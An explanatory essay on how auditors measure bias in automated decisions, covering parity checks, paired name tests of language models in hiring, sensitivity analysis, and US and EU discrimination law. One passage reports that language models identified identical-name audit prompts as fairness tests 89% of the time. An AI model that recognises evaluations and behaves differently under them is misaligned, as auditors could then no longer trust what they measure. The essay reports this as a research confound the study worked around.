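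Equal repayment rates can also hide a bias. Suppose each white applicant has a 95% or 50% chance of repaying, and each Black applicant has a 95%, 91% or 50% chance. If the bank requires at least a 90% chance from white applicants and at least a 94% chance from Black applicants, then 95% of borrowers in each group repay, even though the bank has rejected Black applicants with a 91% chance, who met the standard for white applicants.

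### Paired tests

Paired tests are audit studies in which researchers submit applications that are identical except for the names. The tests avoid confounding because the researchers assign the names at random. The researchers need no records of past decisions, but they need a decision-maker who will consider invented applicants, so they couldn't use this method to test a school district's dismissals of teachers.

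These tests need large samples because the effects are often small. In a field experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found that the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used the same design in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* to test 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs of applications for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 points. The models from 2024 onwards either had no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3 points.

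An average can still hide effects in opposite directions. Llama 3.1 8B treated the two applicants differently in 3,643 pairs. Its 3-point gap implies that it favored the Black-sounding name in about 2,180 of them and the white-sounding name in about 1,460. Every newer model, including those with no significant gap, decided at least 547 pairs differently. Some of these differences may be reactions to particular names rather than to race. They are not ordinary random variation, because Gao and colleagues set the models to give the same answer each time.

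The way researchers ask the question also matters. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent language models about hiring, lending and medical triage. They asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any from race or sex on the rankings.

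A result like this could mean that the models are fair, that the test is too weak, or that the models detected the test. Vohra and Ravikiran checked the last two possibilities. They planted artificial disparities and could reliably detect large ones, but not ones as small as those in dispute. When the applications in a ranking were identical apart from the names, the models always ranked them equally, and 89% of the time they described the request as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore also mixed strong and weak applications, giving each race each quality of application equally often. With these mixed applications, the models described the request as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time.

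One of the researchers' follow-up tests at first had the same confounding it was meant to avoid. After they reworded the instructions, applications with Black-sounding names appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but in that sample those names were on weaker applications. On the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points. Randomising or balancing the names protects a comparison only if the names stay balanced in every subset the researchers analyse.

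A paired test measures the reaction to a signal, such as a name, usually at one stage of a process. It can't detect bias at a later interview or bias that already affected an applicant's education. Names also suggest social class, and a name may not convey the intended signal to some employers or models.

### Changing one input of an automated system

An auditor with access to an automated system can run real cases through it and change only the group attribute. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes this as a paired test with the algorithm in the employer's place. For the teachers, the auditor would make two copies of the district's 10,000 records, entering a low-level class for every teacher in one and a high-level class in the other, and leaving each school's location unchanged. The difference between the system's firing rates on the two copies is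 the average effect of class level, with no need to adjust for location.

The test also solves the problem of small and empty strata. If only 40 teachers have low-level classes in rich areas, the auditor can enter thousands of invented teachers like them. The test also works when two inputs match in every real record.

This check requires permission to run the system, or at least to send it many cases, and the auditor must test the version in use. The result covers only what happens inside the system. If a head teacher can overrule a dismissal, and does so more often for some teachers than others, the auditor also needs records of the final decisions.

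Changing one field may also miss part of its effect. Suppose the system uses test scores from the end of the year, which depend partly on the students' initial level. If the auditor changes the initial level but not the final scores, the auditor measures only the direct effect of the initial level. To measure the whole effect, the auditor must also estimate how the final scores would have changed, which again requires a causal model.

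Changing only one thing is even harder in free text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews studies in which language models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and in which the prose of résumés revealed people's identity after researchers had removed identifying details. Changing only the name would miss such reactions, as it did with the online biographies.

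### When a confounder is missing from the records

Suppose an auditor can't test the system directly, has no record of where the teachers work, and knows only that the system fires 5.8% of each group and that the groups are equally large. If everyone had low-level classes, the half who already have them would still face a 5.8% risk, but the risk for the other half could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The overall rate would therefore be between 2.9% and 52.9%. The range is the same if everyone had high-level classes, so without further assumptions, the average effect of class level on the risk of being fired could be anywhere from −50 to +50 percentage points.

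A sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming a limit on how strong the missing confounder can be. This limit, Γ (gamma), is the largest factor by which the confounder can multiply or divide the odds of having a particular class level. In the teacher example, the overall odds of a low-level class are 1 to 1, but they are 4 to 1 in poor areas and 1 to 4 in rich ones, so the true Γ is 4.

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, use limits of this kind. For a rare outcome like dismissal, their formulas give

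highest rate = observed rate × [Γ − (Γ − 1) × P(A=a)]

lowest rate = observed rate × [1/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) × P(A=a)].

With Γ = 4 and groups of equal size, the multipliers are 2.5 and 0.625. The highest rate corresponds to the case in which all the dismissals in a group happen where that group is rare, so that each of them counts for more after adjustment. The 5.8% becomes a range from 3.6% to 14.5%, which contains both true adjusted rates, 13% and about 4.4%. Other values of Γ give:

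| Γ | Lowest rate for either group | Highest rate for either group | Largest possible effect, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 4.4% | 8.7% | 4.4 points |
| 4 | 3.6% | 14.5% | 10.9 points |

The auditor can also calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to hide an effect of a given size. To hide an effect of 8.6 points behind these equal rates, it would need a Γ of at least 3.3. Someone who knew how sharply neighbourhoods divide students by achievement would find that plausible, but it would be much less plausible for a group attribute with no known link to anything that affects dismissal.

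No record contains Γ, so the usefulness of the range depends on how well the auditor chooses Γ. To choose their limit, Jung and colleagues deleted 20 recorded reasons for the stops from artificial data in which they knew the true disparity. A range that allowed for a hidden factor tripling the odds of both a frisk and a weapon still included the true disparity. When they made the same allowance in the real records, Black and Hispanic people were still more likely to be frisked than white people of equal risk.

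Schröder and colleagues extended the analysis to direct, indirect and confounded parts, and trained prediction models to keep the worst case for each part small. In artificial data with a hidden confounder, the direct effect of an ordinary model was between 0.06 and 0.14. Training a model on the assumption that there was no hidden confounder reduced the effect to between 0.05 and 0.06, while their method reduced it to between 0 and 0.01. In data on drug offenders from a US survey of prisoners, the ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while their model predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in the real data, so this doesn't confirm that the new predictions are fair.

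*The Fragility of Fairness* applies sensitivity analysis to faulty records. One test on the Adult census data used a model trained to have equal error rates. With up to 5% of the outcomes wrong and 5% of the population missing, the true gap in error rates could be the maximum possible. Across 14 datasets, statistical parity was the most robust measure. This means only that faulty records distort the rate gap less than they distort other measures, partly because it does not use the true outcomes.

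Ranges can also be too wide to be useful. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* considers many possible hidden factors that fit both the COMPAS data and a causal graph, and reports the range that covers 95% of the results. Being under 30 rather than over 30 directly raised the chance of a high risk score by between 3 and 45 points, and the part of the age difference due to confounding was between −26 and +32 points.

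African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score, and the range for the confounded part was narrow, from 23 to 28 points. The direct and indirect effects were exactly zero only because the graph had no arrows leading from race to the score. The researchers got the graph from an algorithm that assumes faithfulness, as the PC algorithm does, and then refined it with background knowledge. In the teacher data, such algorithms miss the link between class level and firing, so any range calculated from the resulting graph would put the effect of class level at zero.

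## Whether the adjusted figure is the right measure of bias

For the teacher-firing system, the rate check gives a difference of zero and the adjustment formula gives 8.6 percentage points. The case for trusting the adjusted figure is an argument about what bias is:

1. Bias is an effect of the group attribute on the decision.
2. Differences that come from a confounder are not bias.
3. One average over the whole population represents the effect.
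4. Therefore, a check that passes the teacher system has failed.

Critics can object to each of the three premises.

### Equal rates as a goal

Statistical parity can be a goal for how a society distributes jobs, loans and school places, rather than a test of what caused a decision. A city that wants its police force to resemble its population can compare hiring rates without knowing why they differ. If equal rates are the goal, the teacher system meets it, and the 8.6-point effect is irrelevant.

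Parity is also practical to use because it needs no reliable record of who deserved the outcome. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, note that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it for this reason. They also show a drawback, using a hypothetical mortgage example in which 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. A bank that picked exactly the people who would repay would fail a parity check. The bank in the example instead selects 30% of each group, including 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. Its error rates are therefore equal too, but its selection is no better than a lottery. They show that when groups differ in this way, only a random choice can satisfy both parity and equalised odds.

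Parity is a plausible goal only for groups whose share of the outcome matters in itself. Teachers with low-level classes may be in that group for only one school year, and it is hard to see why anyone would want them to have an equal share of dismissals regardless of the reasons. The case for parity is much stronger for race or sex.

A district may also have to choose between parity and removing the effect of class level. Suppose it drops class level from the system but still fires 1.2% of teachers in poor areas and 10.4% of those in rich ones. It would then fire 152 of the 5,000 teachers with low-level classes (3.04%) and 428 of the 5,000 with high-level classes (8.56%). Class level would no longer affect anyone's risk of being fired, but the system would fail the rate check. A district that used the check to look for bias would wrongly conclude that the change had introduced it.

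### The cost of ruling out every effect

Even if bias is an effect of the attribute, forbidding all such effects may be unwise. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) considers a college that has limited places and values both graduation and diversity. The college scores each applicant by the probability of graduating, plus a bonus for belonging to an underrepresented group.

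They prove that requiring the college to satisfy any of the common causal definitions of fairness almost always leads to a "strongly Pareto dominated" policy. This means that everyone who gives positive or neutral weight to both academic preparation and diversity would prefer some other policy. ("Almost always" has a technical sense similar to that in the theorems on exact cancellation: exceptions exist but are vanishingly rare.)

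Under counterfactual fairness, a prominent definition, the college must even admit everyone with the same probability if chance, as well as race, affects test scores. As Nilforoshan and colleagues define it, applicants of a given race with a given score must have the same average chance of admission as they would have had if they were of another race. Race influences schooling and therefore scores, and because chance also plays a part, the same applicant could have had any of several scores as a member of the other group.

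Some combination of race and score has the highest chance of admission. Applicants with that combination could have had various scores in the other group, and their average chance there can be equally high only if every one of those scores also has the highest chance. The same reasoning then applies to applicants with those scores. If it eventually reaches every score, everyone must have the same chance.

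Made-up figures show why people would reject such a lottery. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 belong to the underrepresented group. Half of those 200 and half of the other 800 are well prepared. If admitted, 90% of well-prepared students and 50% of less-prepared students would graduate. A lottery for 500 places would admit about 100 students from the underrepresented group and produce about 350 graduates. Both numbers would be higher if the college instead admitted all 100 well-prepared students from that group, 20 less-prepared students from that group, and 380 well-prepared students from the rest. It would then have 120 students from the underrepresented group and about 442 graduates.

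This is a strong argument against imposing the definitions as rules, but it doesn't show that they measure the wrong thing. A college can find that race affects its decisions and then decide whether the effect is worth keeping. In the teacher example, removing the effect has no such obvious downside, because the students reached their level before the teacher taught them.

In *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, Traag and Waltman (2022) make this judgement part of their definition of bias, which is a direct causal effect that is *unjustified*. They stress that no one can determine from data whether an effect is justified. They use "disparity" for any effect, direct or indirect, that includes a bias at some step. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, for example, they find that diplomas had an unjustified effect on hiring. Because race affected who had a diploma, this produced a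 racial disparity in hiring, though they find no racial bias. The effect of class level on firing is direct and hard to justify, so it is also a bias under their definition.

### When place carries past injustice

An example from Di Bello and colleagues supports the premise that confounded differences are not bias. In it, courts treat youth as evidence of guilt in violent crimes. Christians tend to be younger than Muslims in one county and older in another, so innocent Christians are more likely than innocent Muslims to be convicted in the first county and less likely in the second. If these differences were bias, the same system would be biased against both religions. Di Bello and colleagues find this implausible, since no defendant would have received a different verdict if they had belonged to the other religion.

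But unlike the link between religion and age in this example, the link between race and neighbourhood often reflects injustice. Suppose the attribute is race in the version of the teacher system where poor areas have the high firing rates. The rate gap is 17.25 points, and adjusting for location leaves 8.6. If past exclusion concentrated the first group in poor areas, that exclusion produced the half of the gap that the adjustment removes, and an auditor who calls that half "spurious" is treating the effect of an injustice as a measurement error.

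One reply is that the auditor's causal graph is wrong. If people were kept out of rich areas because of their race, location is a mediator and the whole 17.25 points is an effect of race. Traag and Waltman treat redlining this way. They argue that if race determines who may live in an area, there is a racial bias in neighbourhoods, which produces a racial disparity in insurance even if insurers are justified in using postcodes. This reply keeps the premise, but the size of the bias then depends on a disputed account of what race is and what it can cause.

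Another reply is that the district did not segregate the city, so perhaps it should answer only for what its own system adds. But the district chose to let location affect dismissals. In *Griggs*, the company had not created the unequal schools that left fewer Black workers with diplomas, but the Supreme Court still held it responsible for a diploma requirement that was not significantly related to the job.

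An auditor can avoid prejudging whether the adjusted figure is the right measure of bias by reporting the confounded part alongside it and explaining where that part comes from. Someone must still decide whether the decision-maker may let the confounder affect people's chances.

### Business necessity

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim propose a rule for making that decision, based on business necessity, the legal doctrine that an employer may use a factor that disadvantages a group if the job requires it. Someone decides whether business necessity covers each route behind a rate gap (direct, indirect or spurious). The part of the gap from a route that isn't covered must be zero, while the part from a covered route must equal the corresponding part of the gap in the real outcome that the system is meant to predict.

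If business necessity covers none of the routes, every part of the disparity must be zero, so the groups have equal rates (demographic parity). If it covers all of them, the result is predictive parity, in which people who receive the same prediction have the same chance of the real outcome, whichever group they belong to. Covering only some routes gives standards in between, so Plečko and Bareinboim see the two kinds of parity as the ends of a spectrum, although no system can satisfy both unless the real outcome is unrelated to the group.

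In the teacher example, suppose that 2% of teachers in poor areas and 6% in rich areas are incompetent, whatever the level of their classes. Then 2.8% of teachers with low-level classes are incompetent, compared with 5.2% of those with high-level classes. This gap of 2.4 points comes entirely from location. If business necessity covers location, the confounded part of the gap in firing rates must also be 2.4 points, so a fair system would fail the rate check. If business necessity doesn't cover location, the confounded part must be zero.

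The direct effect of class level must be zero in both cases, because class level has no effect on competence. The actual system has a direct effect of 2.85 or 14.4 points, depending on the starting group, so it is unfair regardless of what business necessity covers. Equal rates do not make it fair, because the rule requires each part of the difference in rates to have the right size, not just the total.

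The proposal makes the dispute about confounders explicit, but it needs a trustworthy record of the real outcome. If past injustice shaped that outcome, covering a route preserves the injustice. The proposal also leaves the choice of routes to "societal consensus and legal requirements", which are currently changing in the United States.

### One average for opposite effects

The average effect of 8.6 points hides a wrong to another group of teachers, those with high-level classes in poor areas. They are twice as likely to be dismissed as they would be with low-level classes, and they could complain that the system penalises them for the level of their classes. Their complaint stands even though high-level classes protect other teachers elsewhere. Di Bello and colleagues similarly argue that each Black defendant before a biased jury can complain that it would have treated a white defendant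 differently, whatever the overall error rates.

One remedy is to average the sizes of the differences and ignore their directions. This barely changes the result for the teachers. Half of them work where the difference is 1 point in one direction and half where it is 18.25 points in the other, so the average rises from 8.6 points to 9.6. The change is much larger for the start-up that favours young men and older women, where the average direct effect is zero but the average size of the difference is 20 points.

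The premise is therefore false as a general claim. Auditors still can't avoid averages, because even people in the same stratum may be affected in opposite ways, as in the hypothetical admissions process that depended on an unrecorded factor. A district can also use an average to see which of two systems would lead to more teachers losing their jobs. An average is misleading when an auditor reports it without the differences in each stratum.

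The conclusion that the rate check failed is more secure than the figure of 8.6 points, which depends on all three premises. Someone who counts the influence of location as a bias must say that the system has two offsetting biases, and someone who rejects averages must say that it treats different teachers unfairly in different areas. Both would still agree that the check passed a biased system. Only someone who wants equal rates for their own sake can say that the check worked.

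### The four-fifths rule

US employment law gives equal rates some weight but doesn't treat them as proof of fairness. Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people.

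The guidelines also have a "bottom line" provision. If the selection process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually examine its separate steps. An employer with equal overall selection rates can therefore expect less scrutiny from the agencies.

The teacher system would easily pass a four-fifths test based on the share of teachers who keep their jobs:

| | Kept, low-level class | Kept, high-level class | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
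|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district, observed | 94.2% | 94.2% | 1.00 |
| Whole district, adjusted | 87% | 95.6% | 0.91 |
| Poor areas | 99% | 98% | 0.99 |
| Rich areas | 75% | 93.25% | 0.80 |

The ratio in rich areas is 0.804 before rounding, so the system passes even where the bias is greatest. If the test used the adjusted *dismissal* rates instead, the ratio would be 0.34 and the system would fail.

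The rule is lenient when nearly everyone receives the favourable outcome. If an employer keeps 99% of one group, it can dismiss up to 20.8% of another and still pass, although at that limit members of the second group are about 21 times as likely to lose their jobs. The guidelines allow auditors to rely on the statistical significance of the difference, which would catch such a case.

### *Connecticut v. Teal*

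In 1982 the Supreme Court considered whether a favourable overall result excuses a biased step. The state of Connecticut had required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written test before it considered them further:

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) |
| Promoted | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) |

The pass rate for Black candidates was 68% of the rate for white candidates. The state then promoted a much larger share of the Black candidates who had passed than of the white candidates who had passed, so Black candidates were promoted at a higher rate overall. Four Black employees who had failed the test sued, and the state pointed to the final promotion rates in its defence.

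The Court rejected this defence by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the law protects each employee's opportunity to compete, and that favourable treatment of other members of the group does not make up for a discriminatory barrier. Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that a disparate-impact claim is inherently about a group, so the result for the group should matter.

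The majority's reasoning resembles the objection to averages, since the candidates the test excluded gained nothing from the other promotions. But *Teal* concerned steps in a process, while the teacher system's effects offset each other between places. Class level is also not a protected trait, so the decision would not help the teachers. For protected groups, the decision means that equal final rates do not defeat a challenge to an earlier step, though the employer can still defend that step by showing that it is related to the job.

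### US enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact claims. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the change to an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to give such claims low priority. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing them, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

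In June 2026 the Justice Department's legal advisers went further. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) declares the employment commission's guidelines unconstitutional, on the ground that they make employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent. The opinion sets three limits on claims under Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination:

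- An employer needs to show only that a practice is a rational way of serving a valid business purpose.
- The person suing must prove that this specific practice caused the disparity.
- That person must also identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The causation requirement concerns a different cause from the premise that bias is an effect. An auditor asks whether the group attribute affects the decision, while a court following the opinion would ask whether the employer's practice produced the gap between groups. A diploma requirement, for example, can produce a racial gap even if the decision does not depend on anyone's race.

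The Office of Legal Counsel also takes a position on confounding in the opinion. Quoting an earlier Supreme Court case, it argues that businesses should not face lawsuits over "racial disparities they did not create". In Plečko and Bareinboim's terms, this would let business necessity cover far more routes. The Office even presumes that high-school graduation requirements are related to the job, although the Supreme Court struck down such a requirement in *Griggs*.

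The main concern is that employers will balance their rates on purpose. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, white firefighters in New Haven did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using them. Deliberate balancing can create an effect of race where none existed. That is not a reason to scrutinize unequal rates less, since a test unrelated to the job can also exclude people unfairly.

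Burrows (2026), a former chair of the employment commission, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that the law should require any screening tool to measure what the job needs, and that disparate-impact law is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated tools.

The 1978 guidelines were still in effect when the Office of Legal Counsel wrote its opinion, but the commission plans to withdraw its part in them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and other agencies could keep their own interpretations. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines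 Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't change Title VII or end private and state-law claims. *Teal* also remains a precedent.

### A favourable rate before the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court is now considering whether a favourable overall rate can defeat a claim of *intentional* discrimination. Montgomery County, Maryland, chooses students for four selective middle schools by lottery. Students in richer schools need higher test scores to enter the lottery, and Asian American students are concentrated in those schools. Some parents claim that the county designed the policy to admit fewer Asian American students. The county says the lottery is race-neutral.

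ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American students were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. This amounts to comparing admission rates, because a group's share of places is at least as large as its share of applicants exactly when its admission rate is at least as high as everyone else's.

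The courts followed an earlier case about a selective high school in Virginia. Before the school changed its policy, Asian American applicants received between 65% and 75% of the offers. After the change, they received 54.36% of the offers and made up slightly less than half of the applicants, according to JD Supra, so they were about 1.2 times as likely as others to get an offer.

Justice Samuel Alito, who wanted the Supreme Court to hear the Virginia case, thought the appeals court had made the wrong comparison, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains. He would have compared an Asian American applicant's chances before and after the change. That comparison measures the new policy's effect on the group, but it could also mislead if the number or quality of applicants changed at the same time. Even a real drop would not prove intent, because a policy adopted for other reasons can reduce a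 group's share.

In the pending case *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the Supreme Court is considering whether challengers must show an aggregate disparate impact relative to the applicant pool. The parents' lawyers argue that if they must, an institution that discriminates on purpose could protect itself by keeping the overall rates equal. This argument has the same logic as *Teal*. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could also affect employment law.

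### New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of automated hiring tools, sets no minimum impact ratio, so a tool can't pass or fail under the law. When a vendor reports that its tool "passed", the vendor or auditor usually chose the standard, often a ratio of four-fifths. The employer remains subject to other discrimination laws whatever the ratios are.

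European Union law has no four-fifths rule. Its equality directives prohibit direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment because of a protected trait. They also prohibit indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage without being an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. If a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. Equal overall rates may help the employer's case, but they don't justify treating an individual worse because of a protected trait.

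Claimants may struggle to find such facts inside an automated system. Binkyte and colleagues cite *State v. Pickett*, a US case about DNA-matching software that, by one estimate, would take up to eight and a half years to reverse-engineer. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the defendant was entitled to the source code under a protective order. Claimants without such access may have only general expert assessments of the software. These are weak evidence about one person's case, since a system can perform well overall and still treat some people worse because of a protected trait.

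The EU's AI Act classes most hiring tools as high-risk and requires their developers to examine the training data for possible biases. It does not require a specific fairness measure or set a maximum rate gap. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. In the meantime, the equality directives apply to automated hiring.
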